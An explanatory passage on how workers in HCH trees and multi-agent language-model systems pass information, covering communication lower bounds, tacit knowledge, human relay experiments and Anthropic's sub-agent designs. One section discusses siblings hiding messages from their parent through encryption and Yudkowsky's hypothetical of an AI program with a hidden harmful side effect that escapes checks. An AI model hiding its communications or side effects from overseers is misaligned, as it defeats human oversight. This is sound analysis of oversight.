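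The missing round hardly matters for very long chains. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* that the siblings need a number of bits at least proportional to k log(n/k), however many rounds they use. Once k is larger than about √n, which is 1,000 for these archives, following the chain already takes so many bits that doing without a round multiplies the total by at most a roughly constant factor.

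*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) considers a chain of k look-ups in a collection of facts divided among several agents. In the worst case, the number of sequential steps and the amount of communication both grow in proportion to k, whether there are two agents or many, so adding agents doesn't necessarily help. The agents need fewer exchanges if one of them happens to have several consecutive facts.

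Some chains can be followed in fewer rounds. Suppose 1,000 bottom workers each have a different table with 1,000 entries, and the chain uses each table once, in a fixed order. Two neighbouring tables combine into one that jumps two steps, and two of those combine into one that jumps four. *CLIQUE HERE*, a paper on networks in which computers exchange short messages, describes this "pointer doubling" as the standard way to solve the problem in a number of rounds proportional to log n. In the tree, a parent can combine its ten children's tables and pass up the result, as it would with a total. This takes one round of delegation at each level, instead of 1,000 rounds for a chain that goes back and forth. But the tree again saves rounds by moving more text, since each parent has to read ten tables of 1,000 entries.

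### Dividing the task anew

All these lower bounds assume that only A can supply A's information and only B can supply B's. This is often false in HCH. If the two lists of names were part of the original question, or if A and B have written them down and returned labels for them, the lists don't have to stay separate, and the parent can divide the work differently instead of relaying messages between A and B.

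Suppose each list has 10,000 names and a worker can see 1,000 names at once. The parent can cut each list into 20 blocks of 500 and give each pair of blocks, one from each list, to a different worker to compare. This takes 20 × 20 = 400 workers. Any name on both lists must turn up in one of the comparisons. Each worker returns a common name or "none", and the parents merge these answers as they pass up the tree.

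The workers don't have to talk to each other, and they can all work at the same time. With ten children per worker, 400 comparisons fit into three levels of delegation. But the workers read 400,000 names in total, 20 times as many as the lists contain. In general, two lists of n names each need (2n/w)² workers if each worker can see w names. Lists ten times as long need 100 times as many workers, so two lists of 100,000 names need 40,000 workers.

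Sorting the names first cuts the job from 400 workers to 45. Twenty workers each take 1,000 names and sort them into 25 sections of the alphabet, chosen to be about equally full. Then 25 more workers each take one section and compare the two lists' names in it, about 400 from each list. This needs a second round, because the comparisons can't start until the sorting is done.

But sorting only works if matching items end up next to each other, as names in a standard spelling do. Two wordings of the same mathematical lemma may start with completely different words, so somebody has to look at them side by side. The 400 comparisons may then be the better plan, even though they take more work.

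Both plans need data pointers, because a parent that can see only 1,000 names can't copy 20,000 of them into questions. It can instead hand out labels for blocks of names it has never opened.

The ten references are even easier to handle. If A and B return labels for their archives, the parent can save nine rounds by giving both labels to a single new worker. Suppose each archive has contents pages with ten labels on a page. Finding one file among a million then takes six pages, so the worker can follow the whole chain by opening 60 pages and ten files. The ten steps must still happen in order, but opening a page takes a moment, while a round between siblings lasts until the slower one finishes.

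The parent can't freely divide the work if only one sibling has the information. A may have got its names from a witness who spoke to it once and won't speak again, so a fresh copy of A couldn't produce the list. Or A may have made choices that another copy would make differently. A can still write down what it has and return a label for it, which lets the parent divide the work as it likes. But this works only for what A knows it knows and has time to write down. If a name would mean something to A only when B mentioned it, A has no reason to list it.

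## Coordination that relays do not reproduce

When two siblings talk directly, one may recognise a name that it never thought to write down. A relay loses this because it carries only what somebody has put into words. Message length has little to do with this problem, or with those that arise when nobody realises that a message is needed, when the outside world changes between messages, or when the parent must not know what the siblings tell each other.

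### What workers know but don't write

If B can contact A directly, it can ask about A's code while A still has the whole problem in mind. In a relay, A1 has gone and B's question reaches A1's replacement, A2, who has only A1's notes. Ought accepts this for human workers and relies on the notes to give the replacement a "roughly comparable" state of mind.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and one of the best-known studies of it also involved go-betweens.

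In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what written sources left out. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Visitors saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

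Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. This suggests that a parent may also fail to carry A's knowledge to B.

Some of the failures happened simply because the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles always showed it had succeeded but never gave enough detail for others to do the same. Copies of one worker have no reason to withhold details like this. But Collins also found failures of communication that honesty wouldn't have prevented. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth used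 pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The first laboratory couldn't have written down that precision was unnecessary, because it didn't know.

Notes can also fail when they contain the answer. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to extend it and received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. The first group then reviewed the second group's plans. In several major cases, the plans ignored features that the documents discussed at length and added patches that would have ruined the design. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives.

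Naur concludes that recovering a programmer's understanding of a program from documents alone is "strictly impossible". In an essay on Naur's work, Miller notes that this claim has won less praise than the rest of the argument. Naur's cases come from his own experience and that of people he knew. They show that good documents can be insufficient, but not that better ones would always fail. The compiler story also suggests that review works well if the reviewers still have the original understanding. A parent could similarly relay B's plans to A for review. In weak HCH, though, the reviewer would be A2, who is in much the same position as the second group.

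HCH has one advantage over the laboratories, because each copy starts with all of the original's tacit knowledge. If Hugh has built TEA lasers, so has every parent in the tree. The relay loses only what A has learned since it started, which may be very little after 15 minutes. It could be much more after months of work, but the designs usually rule that out. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky says that the workers get only one day because training needs many examples of their work, and there would be too few if each took a month. Christiano replies that even people with little time will eventually reach good enough answers. Whoever is right, linked siblings with the same time limit would also lack any understanding that takes months to form.

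When the worker is a program, the best substitute is to store it and resume the right version. When the worker is a person, the parent can ask for fuller notes, but these also have limits. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, reports that the researcher Renee Wegrzyn's laboratory notebook recorded only a fraction of what she did, and that she then had to shorten her records further for publication. A relay can lose knowledge at the same two points, when A writes its notes and when the parent summarises them, and data pointers prevent only the second loss.

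The parent can also give A2 everything that A1 read and let A2 work through the problem from the start. Naur recommends something similar when a program's original team has gone: a new team should discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he thinks may cost no more than keeping it. In the tree, this works only if A2 has enough time, and A2 can't recreate a conversation with a witness who spoke only once.

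### What nobody thinks to ask

In the first relay, A knew that somebody else was writing the reading code. Suppose another worker, D, in a distant branch, is writing code to send a reminder one hour before each appointment. D needs the finding about time zones as much as B does. But A doesn't know that the program will send reminders, D doesn't know that the times are ambiguous, and their common ancestor has no reason to ask either of them. D might overhear A complaining about Berlin if they shared an office, but in HCH someone must first realise that there is something to pass on.

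Asking A more questions may not help. Some scientists in the laser study answered visitors truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept important details secret because the visitors didn't know what to ask. A parent can miss details in the same way even if A hides nothing. Seeing the work directly can reveal what questions miss. A member of the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He could see this only because he had experience with earlier lasers.

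The structure of a tree also makes lucky meetings unlikely. Collins draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued that chains of close contacts soon lead back to the same small group. Collins suggests that ideas may therefore need looser acquaintances to move between scientific fields, but workers in HCH have no such acquaintances.

But being able to communicate doesn't guarantee that people will find out whom to contact. Leaving out the most advanced British laboratory, eight of the 15 possible pairs among the other six hadn't heard of each other's work on the laser. Collins told them about it, but they made no new contacts, which he attributed mainly to competition. Copies wouldn't compete, but with 999 colleagues to choose from, A might still never think of writing to D.

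One substitute is to report everything upward. Suppose each of 1,000 bottom workers lists 20 findings and describes its task. Somebody then has to compare 20,000 findings with 1,000 tasks. If one worker can compare 100 findings with 100 tasks, this takes 200 × 10 = 2,000 workers, twice as many as did the original work. D also needs a successor to use the result. This is a lot of extra work, but it's possible if A lists the finding. A might not, just as the laboratory that filed its electrodes by hand might never have thought to report that precision didn't matter.

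With Ought's reflection command, D can search for itself. The command "Reflect" returns a label for the entire tree of pages, which D can hand to its children with a question. Ought's examples include asking how much of the budget the workers spent on each kind of operation. For D, a search could go like this:

1. D asks a child to look through the pages above D and find the other branches of the project.
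2. The child finds a question about saving appointments and sends a child of its own to A's page.
3. That worker reads A's remark about time zones and passes it back to D.

The search succeeds only if A has already written the remark. If A and D work at the same time, A's page may still be empty when D looks. D's answer now depends on both the text of its question and the state of the tree, so another worker who asks the same question later can't safely reuse the stored answer.

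A thorough search takes many calls. If one worker can read ten pages, D needs 100 workers to read 1,000 pages and ten more to combine their reports. If every bottom worker does this, the searches take 110,000 calls in total. A shared index would reduce that number, but whoever writes it has to guess what the workers will look for.

D also has to choose a question. The right one is "Would anything here change my work?", but answering it requires understanding both D's task and the pages. "Has anyone written about time zones?" is easier to answer, but D has no reason to ask it. Ought doubts whether workers can understand a large computation piece by piece. This doubt seems less serious for the time zone remark, because someone can see the connection from one page and D's task. It is much more serious for a problem that appears only when someone considers five pages together.

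### A world that doesn't wait

Suppose A and B both have questions for the future user of the appointments program. Looking something up in Wikipedia is easy to fit into HCH because the page will probably stay the same while the tree works, but every message to a user changes what the user knows and expects. If A and B write to the user at the same time, their conversations may interfere. If they could talk to each other directly, they could agree on who writes first and react together to each reply.

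Ought's first solution is a single-use resource pointer, a label such as &1 that nobody can copy. In the appointments program, it would work like this:

1. The parent gives &1 to A and thereby loses access to the user.
2. A asks whether the user often travels between time zones. Sending the message uses up &1.
3. The user's reply arrives with a new pointer, &2.
4. A returns its findings and &2 to the parent, who gives &2 to B.

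Unlike a stored worker, a user cannot be returned to the moment before A's question, so the rules allow only one conversation. Under these rules, if A forgets to return &2, nobody in the tree can reach the user again.

Taking turns prevents interference but adds rounds. If ten siblings each have one question, passing the pointer around takes ten turns. The parent can instead collect all the questions in one round, send them in one message, and hand out the replies in another round. But the siblings then can't ask follow-up questions, and the answer to the first question may make the seventh pointless.

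The same pointer can control a file that people or programs outside the tree also use. If they don't need the file until the work is finished, the parent can treat it as ordinary data. A and B then each edit their own copy, and the parent merges the changes, though the changes may conflict.

In Ought's second solution, the workers never interact with the user directly. The top worker receives a label for the transcript so far and decides which message to send next. The system sends that message, adds the user's reply to the transcript and runs the whole tree again. A and B always see the same transcript, and requests from both have a chance to reach the top before any message is sent. If A needs to know something, it says so in its answer and leaves the question to a later run.

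Suppose the tree has four levels and ten children per parent, for a total of 1,111 workers. A conversation in which the tree sends 30 messages takes 33,330 calls. Ought's stale markers would reduce this to about 2,700 calls if each reply affected 5% of the pages.

Neither method reproduces a conversation in which A and B react to the user together, moment by moment. At 15 minutes a step, each message takes an hour even if everyone in the tree delegates in a single round. Marking pages as stale saves work, but a change at the bottom may still have to pass through every level before the next message is ready.

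### Messages the parent must not read

Siblings with direct links can also keep secrets from their parent. In the vote on whether to put a bar, a comma or a tab before the title, they might want the parent to know how many chose the comma but not who did. A could pick a random number, say 583, add 1 because it voted for the comma, and send 584 to the next sibling. Each sibling then adds 1 or 0 and passes on the result. The last sends the sum back to A, which subtracts 583 and reports the total.

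If the parent relays these messages, it sees 584, then 585, then 585 again, and learns that the second sibling chose the comma and the third didn't. When A reports the total, the parent can work out the 583 and A's own vote too. The total is still correct, so the tree's final answer changes only if workers vote differently when the parent can see their votes. Copies of one worker may not care, but if the tree is meant to imitate an organisation with secret ballots or sealed bids, relaying the messages removes the secrecy the protocol was meant to provide.

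Data pointers don't keep a message secret from the parent. The parent can forward a pointer without opening it, but anyone who holds a pointer can open it. The system could let only B open A's message, but this would amount to a direct link between A and B that the parent switches on.

Encryption doesn't help in weak HCH either. Under Christiano's definition, all the workers are copies of Hugh, so the parent knows any old password that A and B share. Anything else B knows about A's message must come from the question the parent wrote. The parent can give the same text to another child, remove any request for secrecy, and ask what the message means. That child has the same abilities and information as B, so it can decode the message if B can.

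Public-key encryption normally removes the need for a shared password. B would publish a public key for encrypting messages and keep the matching private key for decrypting them. But in weak HCH, B1 has to return its answer before A can use the public key, and after that B1 no longer exists. B2 can get the private key only through the parent.

In strong HCH, a stored version of B can keep the private key, so encryption can protect messages from a parent who only reads what it forwards. But a parent who interferes can replace B's public key with its own, read A's message, and re-encrypt it for B. A and B couldn't use a password to detect this, because the parent knows every password they shared before the copying. The parent could also use reflection to look for the private key on B's page.

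The lack of privacy has advantages for the people who design these systems. Ought wants effects to pass through the parent so that each worker's goal stays clear. Secret messages would also make it harder to detect harmful behaviour. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and getting one that also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Anyone can test whether the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else.

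Christiano hopes to catch such side effects with an overseer that is more capable than the system it checks and has some insight into that system's thinking. A private channel would remove some of the evidence this overseer needs, but a parent who forwards long notes unread also misses that evidence.

### Impossible or only expensive

Two of the limits follow from the definition of weak HCH. A child receives only the text of its question, so a person's exact state of mind can't pass from A1 to A2. And when a message passes through the parent, the parent can learn whatever B could learn from it. Extra calls can't remove either limit. Worker pointers can remove the first if the worker is a program that the system can store. They weaken the second only if the parent doesn't interfere with the messages or inspect B's page.

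Relays can share chance discoveries if somebody writes them down. Workers can then compare every finding with every task, though the result may not justify the number of calls. If A never mentions the time zones because they seem too trivial, the finding stays in A's unwritten state, and the parent can't pass it on.

Interaction with the outside world is harder to classify. Single-use pointers are designed to prevent two siblings from talking to the same user at once, but the siblings can still take turns or combine their questions. This works only if the user is willing to wait long enough. If the user leaves after ten minutes and the tree needs an hour to write a reply, a larger budget for calls doesn't help.

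## Tests with people who pass work on

Researchers can test, without copies of a worker, how well a person can continue from someone else's notes. Ought ran such a test from September to November 2018 by having volunteers write programs in relay.

### Ten minutes each

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually take a short program to solve. An easy one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a player who had seen none of this work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

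The 103 programmers who took part started 40 problems and solved four. Of the 40, 25 got more than five players. The programmers worked for 48 hours in total, over 288 turns, or about seven turns per problem.

Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, which means 48 hours would be enough for 32 to 144 problems. But Ought didn't time anyone working alone under the same conditions. The average problem also got only 72 minutes of work, and some relays stopped close to the answer. After 13 attempts at a problem called "A Scoop of Blancmange", the result was wrong by only 0.00000001. Ought concluded that for inexperienced players, working in relay is probably less efficient than working alone.

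The players worked one after another in a chain, not a tree. Everyone saw the whole problem and no parent carried messages between siblings, so Ought was testing iteration. Relays between siblings involve the same kind of handover, because A2 has to continue from A1's notes. A ten-round conversation between two siblings involves 18 such handovers.

A2 has one advantage over the players because the parent writes A2's question and can say what to do next. But the parent also decides what A2 sees, while the players could read everything their predecessors had left.

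### What got lost between players

One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, just reading the problem and the notes took all ten minutes. This is plausible, since ten full pages take about 21 minutes to read at 500 words a page and 240 words a minute.

The same player made the most progress when the notes named a next step. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, so it is the kind of sub-question a parent in HCH should ask.

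Players soon invented conventions to save reading time. They used square brackets and strikethrough to show which notes still mattered, and they spent some turns only on tidying up. A reader of the experiment suggested reserving every nth turn for this, and the players of at least one relay had already written down the idea. But more explanation doesn't always help. The relay project's leader pointed to research in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. When they also tried to pass on a theory of why the tool worked, the next person could do worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged experiments.

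The longest relay had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. Its program recorded which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and Ought thought it had probably contributed to the failure. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was too short for that. A parent might have asked one child to test each small piece of the program, but only if the parent knew what each piece was for, which the players had no time to learn.

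A critic of HCH heard a harsher account from a participant, who said the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This account is second-hand and doesn't fit every case. In one of the four successes, three attempts built quickly on one another and reached the right answer. Still, success on a problem that one player can solve in ten minutes isn't evidence of how well relays work.

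A researcher who defends HCH had predicted something similar before anyone played. The researcher thought that the fifth player might solve a 45-minute problem without using the first four players' notes. For a much harder problem, the researcher expected the relay to take over 50 times as long as one person, or more than 1,500 turns, but would have been considerably more hopeful with half an hour per turn.

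The players were strangers with different skills, so copies of one worker should lose less at each handover, though they would probably still lose something. The player with the ten-page document compared the relay to returning to your own project after a break, when gaps in the notes slow the work even though you wrote them yourself. The project's leader made the same comparison and concluded that you should decide exactly what the answer should contain before handing out part of a problem. This applies directly to parents in a tree. In the appointments program, the parent would ask A for the saving code together with one complete example line from the file.

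### One person in the middle

Laboratory experiments with small groups come closer to siblings under a parent. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, tested 100 students at MIT in groups of five. Partitions hid the members of a group from each other, and they could communicate only by pushing written cards through slots. By closing some of the slots, Leavitt created four networks:

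- In the wheel, one member in the middle could write to the other four, who could write only to the middle.
- In the Y, three members had links to the middle, and the fifth had a link to one of those three.
- In the chain, the members formed a row.
- In the circle, the two ends of the row also had a link.

The wheel is a parent with four children. The Y and the chain are also trees, with a depth of two, if we put the middle member at the top. Only the circle has a link that a tree would lack. Unlike workers in weak HCH, the members could write as often as they liked and remembered what had happened before.

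Each member received a card with five of the same six symbols, and each card lacked a different symbol. Only one symbol was therefore on all five cards, and every member had to find out which. Any network of n people needs at least 2(n − 1) messages for this, n − 1 to bring the information to one person and n − 1 to send out the answer, so five people need at least eight. Five groups worked in each network, and each group did 15 problems.

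| Network | Fewest messages for one problem | Fastest solution, in seconds | Errors in 15 problems | Errors never corrected | Messages sent by the busiest and quietest positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 19.6 | 50.4 | 16.6 | 6.4 | 90 and 78 |
| Chain | 11.2 | 53.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 82 and 25 |
| Y | 9.8 | 35.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 80 and 24 |
| Wheel | 8.0 | 32.0 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 103 and 26 |

All figures are averages over the five groups. The first two columns use each group's best correct attempt. The last column covers all 15 problems and slightly overcounts because Leavitt counted some cards in more than one category.

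The wheel groups usually had a system by the fourth or fifth problem. The outer members sent their information to the middle member, who worked out the answer and sent it back. The circle groups never settled on a system and just sent messages until somebody could work out the answer. In theory they could have been the fastest, since five people in a circle can finish in three steps if neighbours swap information in the right order, while some of the other networks need five. So a direct link between siblings may save little time if they haven't agreed how to use it.

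The times are weaker evidence than the message counts. On the last problem, the chain groups took from 28 to 220 seconds. Leavitt felt that the experiment hadn't really tested speed, because writing and passing the cards took so much of the time, although the gap between the wheel's and the circle's fastest solutions was unlikely to be due to chance.

In the wheel, the middle member sent almost half of all the messages. In the circle, each member sent nearly as many messages as the wheel's middle member, and the group sent about twice as many in total. Routing everything through one person concentrated the work but reduced the total amount. The middle member was never overloaded, because each problem involved only four other cards with a few symbols on them.

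Leavitt compared the networks with a measure from his thesis adviser, Alex Bavelas, whose work had prompted the experiment. A member's centrality is the sum of every member's distances to all the others, divided by that member's own total. In the wheel, this gives 32/4 = 8 for the middle and 32/7 ≈ 4.6 for everyone else, while in the circle everyone scores 30/6 = 5. Groups in networks with larger differences in centrality sent fewer messages and agreed more on who their leader was. Leavitt warned against applying the measure to groups of other sizes, because the member at the end of a chain scores higher in a longer chain.

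### When the middle gets it wrong

The wheel's error count is high mostly because of one group. Some of its members wrote down the one symbol they lacked, because that was quicker than writing the five they had. The member in the middle mistook these symbols for answers and passed them on to the others. The appointments program fails in much the same way when A changes the file format without telling whoever reads it. The wheel group recovered after a few problems because its members could keep writing to each other.

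Most of the outer members also could not notice such a mistake. Every wrong symbol was missing from exactly one card, so if the middle member announced a wrong symbol, at most one of the other four could object that it wasn't on their card. The other three would see a plausible answer. Similarly, if an HCH parent misreads A's note and passes the misreading on to B, B can't notice the mistake.

Each member of the circle had two neighbours and could compare what they said. Members of the circle made the most errors but corrected 61% of them, compared with 37% in the chain and 38% in the Y. Leavitt suggested that people at the edge of a network come to see themselves as subordinates and accept whatever answer they receive. Copies of one worker may not feel that way, but a child with only one source of information still has nothing to compare it with.

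The quicker way of writing cards also spread better in the circle. Two circle groups discovered it, and all five members of each adopted it. In the other networks, 12 groups discovered it but only two adopted it fully, and in at least one wheel group a member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that in a tree, a child's discovery helps its siblings only if the parent recognizes its value.

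Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, regarded this set-up as a prototype of government and business, where people also collect information, decide and then issue orders. But the symbol task suits a tree unusually well because, unlike most government decisions, it can be condensed at each step. In the chain, the second member can send the middle member just the symbols that are on both their own card and the first member's, so the message doesn't get longer on its way up. Similarly, a parent can replace its children's votes with three totals.

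The wheel's advantage may not extend to less tidy work. In a small pilot study by Crino, White and Porfert, published in *Simulation*, people made business decisions in a computer simulation and communicated by telephone, and the chain outperformed the wheel. *Subject Performance in Two Six-Man Communication Network Experiments* describes how groups of six behaved and questions whether "optimal organizational behavior" is a sound idea even for simple tasks.

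### Where to divide a problem

In the symbol experiments, the researchers had already divided the task. A parent in HCH has to find the divisions itself, and some critics think such trees will fail at this step. They argue that good interfaces are scarce. People know how to divide some work, such as the steps of a production line or the supply of interchangeable products in a competitive market, but they are bad at dividing problems nobody has divided before. If someone could do this reliably, the critics say, they could make a great deal of money, and companies would struggle less with coordination.

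One of these critics had watched organisations grow and repeatedly saw the same troubles. Even if a boss explains a whole project in reasonable detail, without dividing it, the staff may build the wrong thing because the boss's words only approximate what the boss wants. It is also hard to judge a specialist's work without knowing the speciality. The critic thinks a lawyer and a business owner who draft a contract together will usually do worse than a business owner who is also an expert in contracts.

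The contract is a poor match for HCH, where parent and child start with the same knowledge. An engineer's account of designing devices in teams of about ten is a better match. The members constantly had to explain things to each other, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm, and an electronics problem might disappear once somebody realised that the customer needed something else. The engineer thought that replacing the ten people with 100 who each had a tenth of the time would ruin the project. If sibling A works on the laser and sibling B on the algorithm, neither may know that a change in B's part would solve A's problem. The parent would have to understand both parts to suggest it.

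The obvious reply is that groups regularly achieve what no individual could. One defender of dividing work said that nearly all start-ups from the Y Combinator programme that sold or went public for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a preliminary look at the evidence, suggests that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence in direct competition.

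The critic answered that successful companies hire more people because they are already valuable, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. More importantly, 100 people working for a month put in 100 times as many hours as one person, so they should get more done. HCH needs the stricter condition that nobody has to do more than a small part of the thinking. A single subproblem that nobody can divide might stop the whole tree.

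Both sides may be right about companies. The engineer's ten people did design better devices than any one of them could have, but they did it by talking to each other constantly. Their success is therefore evidence for groups whose members can talk directly, but little evidence about a tree in which a parent must carry every message. Another participant in the discussion guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people produce ten times as much as one. If that is even roughly true, coordination uses up most of what the extra people could contribute, but they still add something.

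A parent that relays messages between its children has more text to handle when the task is divided badly. Suppose a parent has ten children, who form 45 pairs. With a good division, perhaps only three pairs of children depend on each other's work, and each pair exchanges two messages of 200 tokens. The parent reads each message and copies it into a new question, which takes 3 × 2 × 400 = 2,400 tokens. With a bad division, 30 pairs might need six messages of the same length each. The parent then handles 72,000 tokens, even if it never repeats an earlier message, and needs at least six rounds instead of two.

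Dividing the task differently can also make a relay unnecessary. If the parent has A write the code that saves and reads appointments, and B the code that displays the calendar, A can choose any file format without telling anyone. A and B still have to agree on how A's code passes an appointment to B's, but B no longer needs to know about the offset or the bar. However, the parent has to think of this division before anyone writes any code. If it does so only after A1 and B1 have reported, it can still divide the task again, but most of their work will be lost.

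Defenders of HCH also point out that employees compete for credit and promotion, while copies of one person have much less reason to compete and all know any protocol the original learned. The critic partly agreed. The critic and a more optimistic researcher were each asked to imagine a team of their own copies, and both expected a small team to do much better than one copy. But the critic thought their own team would do well "mainly because they just don't end up using very many" copies.

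### How much small trees can tell

The longest of Ought's relays involved 41 people, and the laboratory groups had five or six. By comparison, a tree in which each worker asks two sub-questions has about 1,000 workers after ten levels and about 10³⁰ after a hundred. None of the people in these tests had trained together or agreed in advance how to hand over work.

According to the researcher who had predicted the relay's difficulties, Ought probably didn't expect a few people with little time to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they hadn't read. From early on, it was considering larger trees with stored answers and software to divide some of the questions. The researcher thought Ought had deliberately chosen hard tests. Success would have supported an argument that such a system could be both capable and safe, but the failure was much less informative because a larger tree might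 still succeed.

In 2019 Ought moved from relays to trees, using software called Mosaic that showed each participant one sub-task and nothing else. Ought said the relay results would matter less if dividing work into trees turned out to be the important approach.

Critics don't accept that size will help. In their experience, the problems of a bureaucracy get worse as it grows, and people can defend almost any plan by supposing that everything changes at a scale nobody has tried. Defenders reply that a very large tree could have many independent teams work on the same question and devote over 99% of its effort to checking and criticism, which no company could afford. Critics answer that more checking doesn't help if nobody knows what to check. In the 41-player relay, for example, dozens of people had the chance to look at the faulty line.

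## Language-model agents that report to one coordinator

Unlike a human volunteer, a language model can be copied, and a company can run hundreds of copies at once. Developers use this to build small trees. One agent (a language model that uses tools such as web search in a loop until it finishes a task) divides up a job and hands the pieces to sub-agents that report only to it. The lead agent acts as an HCH parent, and its sub-agents are siblings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described two such systems in detail.

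### A research team that waits

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web and the user's documents. It works like this:

1. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts the context off beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several sub-agents, usually three to five, and gives each a part of the question.
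3. Each sub-agent searches on its own and returns its findings.
4. The lead puts the findings together and either starts more sub-agents or stops.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

Steps 2 to 4 are a round of delegation, with the same drawbacks as a round in weak HCH. The lead waits for every sub-agent in the set to finish. Anthropic notes that, as a result, the lead can't steer sub-agents while they work, the sub-agents can't coordinate, and one slow search can hold up the whole system. Anthropic accepted this because waiting is simpler than running agents asynchronously, which would require keeping their results consistent and stopping errors from spreading between them.

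The isolation caused problems early on. When the lead gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This is agreement in advance, and it works here because the lead can decide who covers which year before anyone starts. More communication didn't always help, since early agents also distracted each other with too many updates.

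On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a task that can be divided by company. In Anthropic's data, teams also used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times). In a separate test of web search, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, and Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. It considered them a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, including most programming.

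In an appendix of tips for developers, Anthropic also suggests that sub-agents save their work in an external store and return only a short reference. The reference works as a data pointer, though Anthropic doesn't call it one. Anthropic recommends this method for code, reports and charts, but doesn't present it as part of the research feature.

### Who can write to whom in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. At first sight its sub-agents look like workers in weak HCH. Each starts with a fresh context. Anthropic tells developers that the parent passes it only the text of a prompt, so the parent has to include any relevant decision in that text. When the sub-agent finishes, it returns a summary. It can also start its own sub-agents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation, and up to 20 can run at once.

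By late 2026, however, these sub-agents had some of the abilities of workers in strong HCH. According to Anthropic, a parent can send a follow-up message to a finished sub-agent, which then resumes with its full history, including its earlier reasoning and tool results. A parent can also correct a sub-agent while it is working. Sub-agents normally run in the background, so the parent can continue its own work without waiting for the slowest one to finish.

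This makes a relay much less work in the appointments program, because the lead can send A's note to the same B that wrote the reader.

Claude Code also has an experimental option, off by default, in which agents message each other directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* compares these agent teams with sub-agents:

| | Sub-agents | Agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to a worker | The agent that started it and, in some sessions, other sub-agents | The lead and every teammate |
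| Who divides the work | The lead | The lead, though teammates can also claim tasks from a shared list |
| Levels below the lead | Up to three by default | One level of teammates |
| Tokens | Fewer | More |
| Best use, according to Anthropic | Focused tasks where only the result matters | Complex work that needs discussion |

In the first row, "some sessions" means those in which the lead has named its sub-agents. Each named sub-agent that has the messaging tool gets a list of the other named agents when it starts, and can write to any of them. The list doesn't update, so a sub-agent may never get the name of a sibling that the lead names later. The lead can name sub-agents only in a session with agent teams switched on, and in most interactive sessions of that kind a named sub-agent becomes a teammate instead. By default, therefore, siblings still can't write to each other.

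In a team, A could send B one sentence about the offset, and B could reply with its request for a vertical bar, while the lead did something else. Only the text of a message would arrive. Anthropic states that messages between separate sessions never include the sender's conversation history or files. A direct link takes fewer hops than a relay, but it doesn't carry A's unwritten state any better.

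Anthropic recommends teams for research and review, for new features that split into separate parts, and for changes that affect several layers of a program. It also suggests using them to find the cause of a bug. For example, if an app exits after one message, five teammates can each investigate a different explanation and try to disprove the others. Anthropic argues that a single agent tends to stop looking once it finds one plausible explanation.

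Yet Anthropic advises using a single session or ordinary sub-agents for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies, even though dependencies are the reason siblings need to talk. It also advises dividing the work so that teammates seldom depend on each other, and giving each of them different files, because two teammates who edit the same file overwrite each other's changes.

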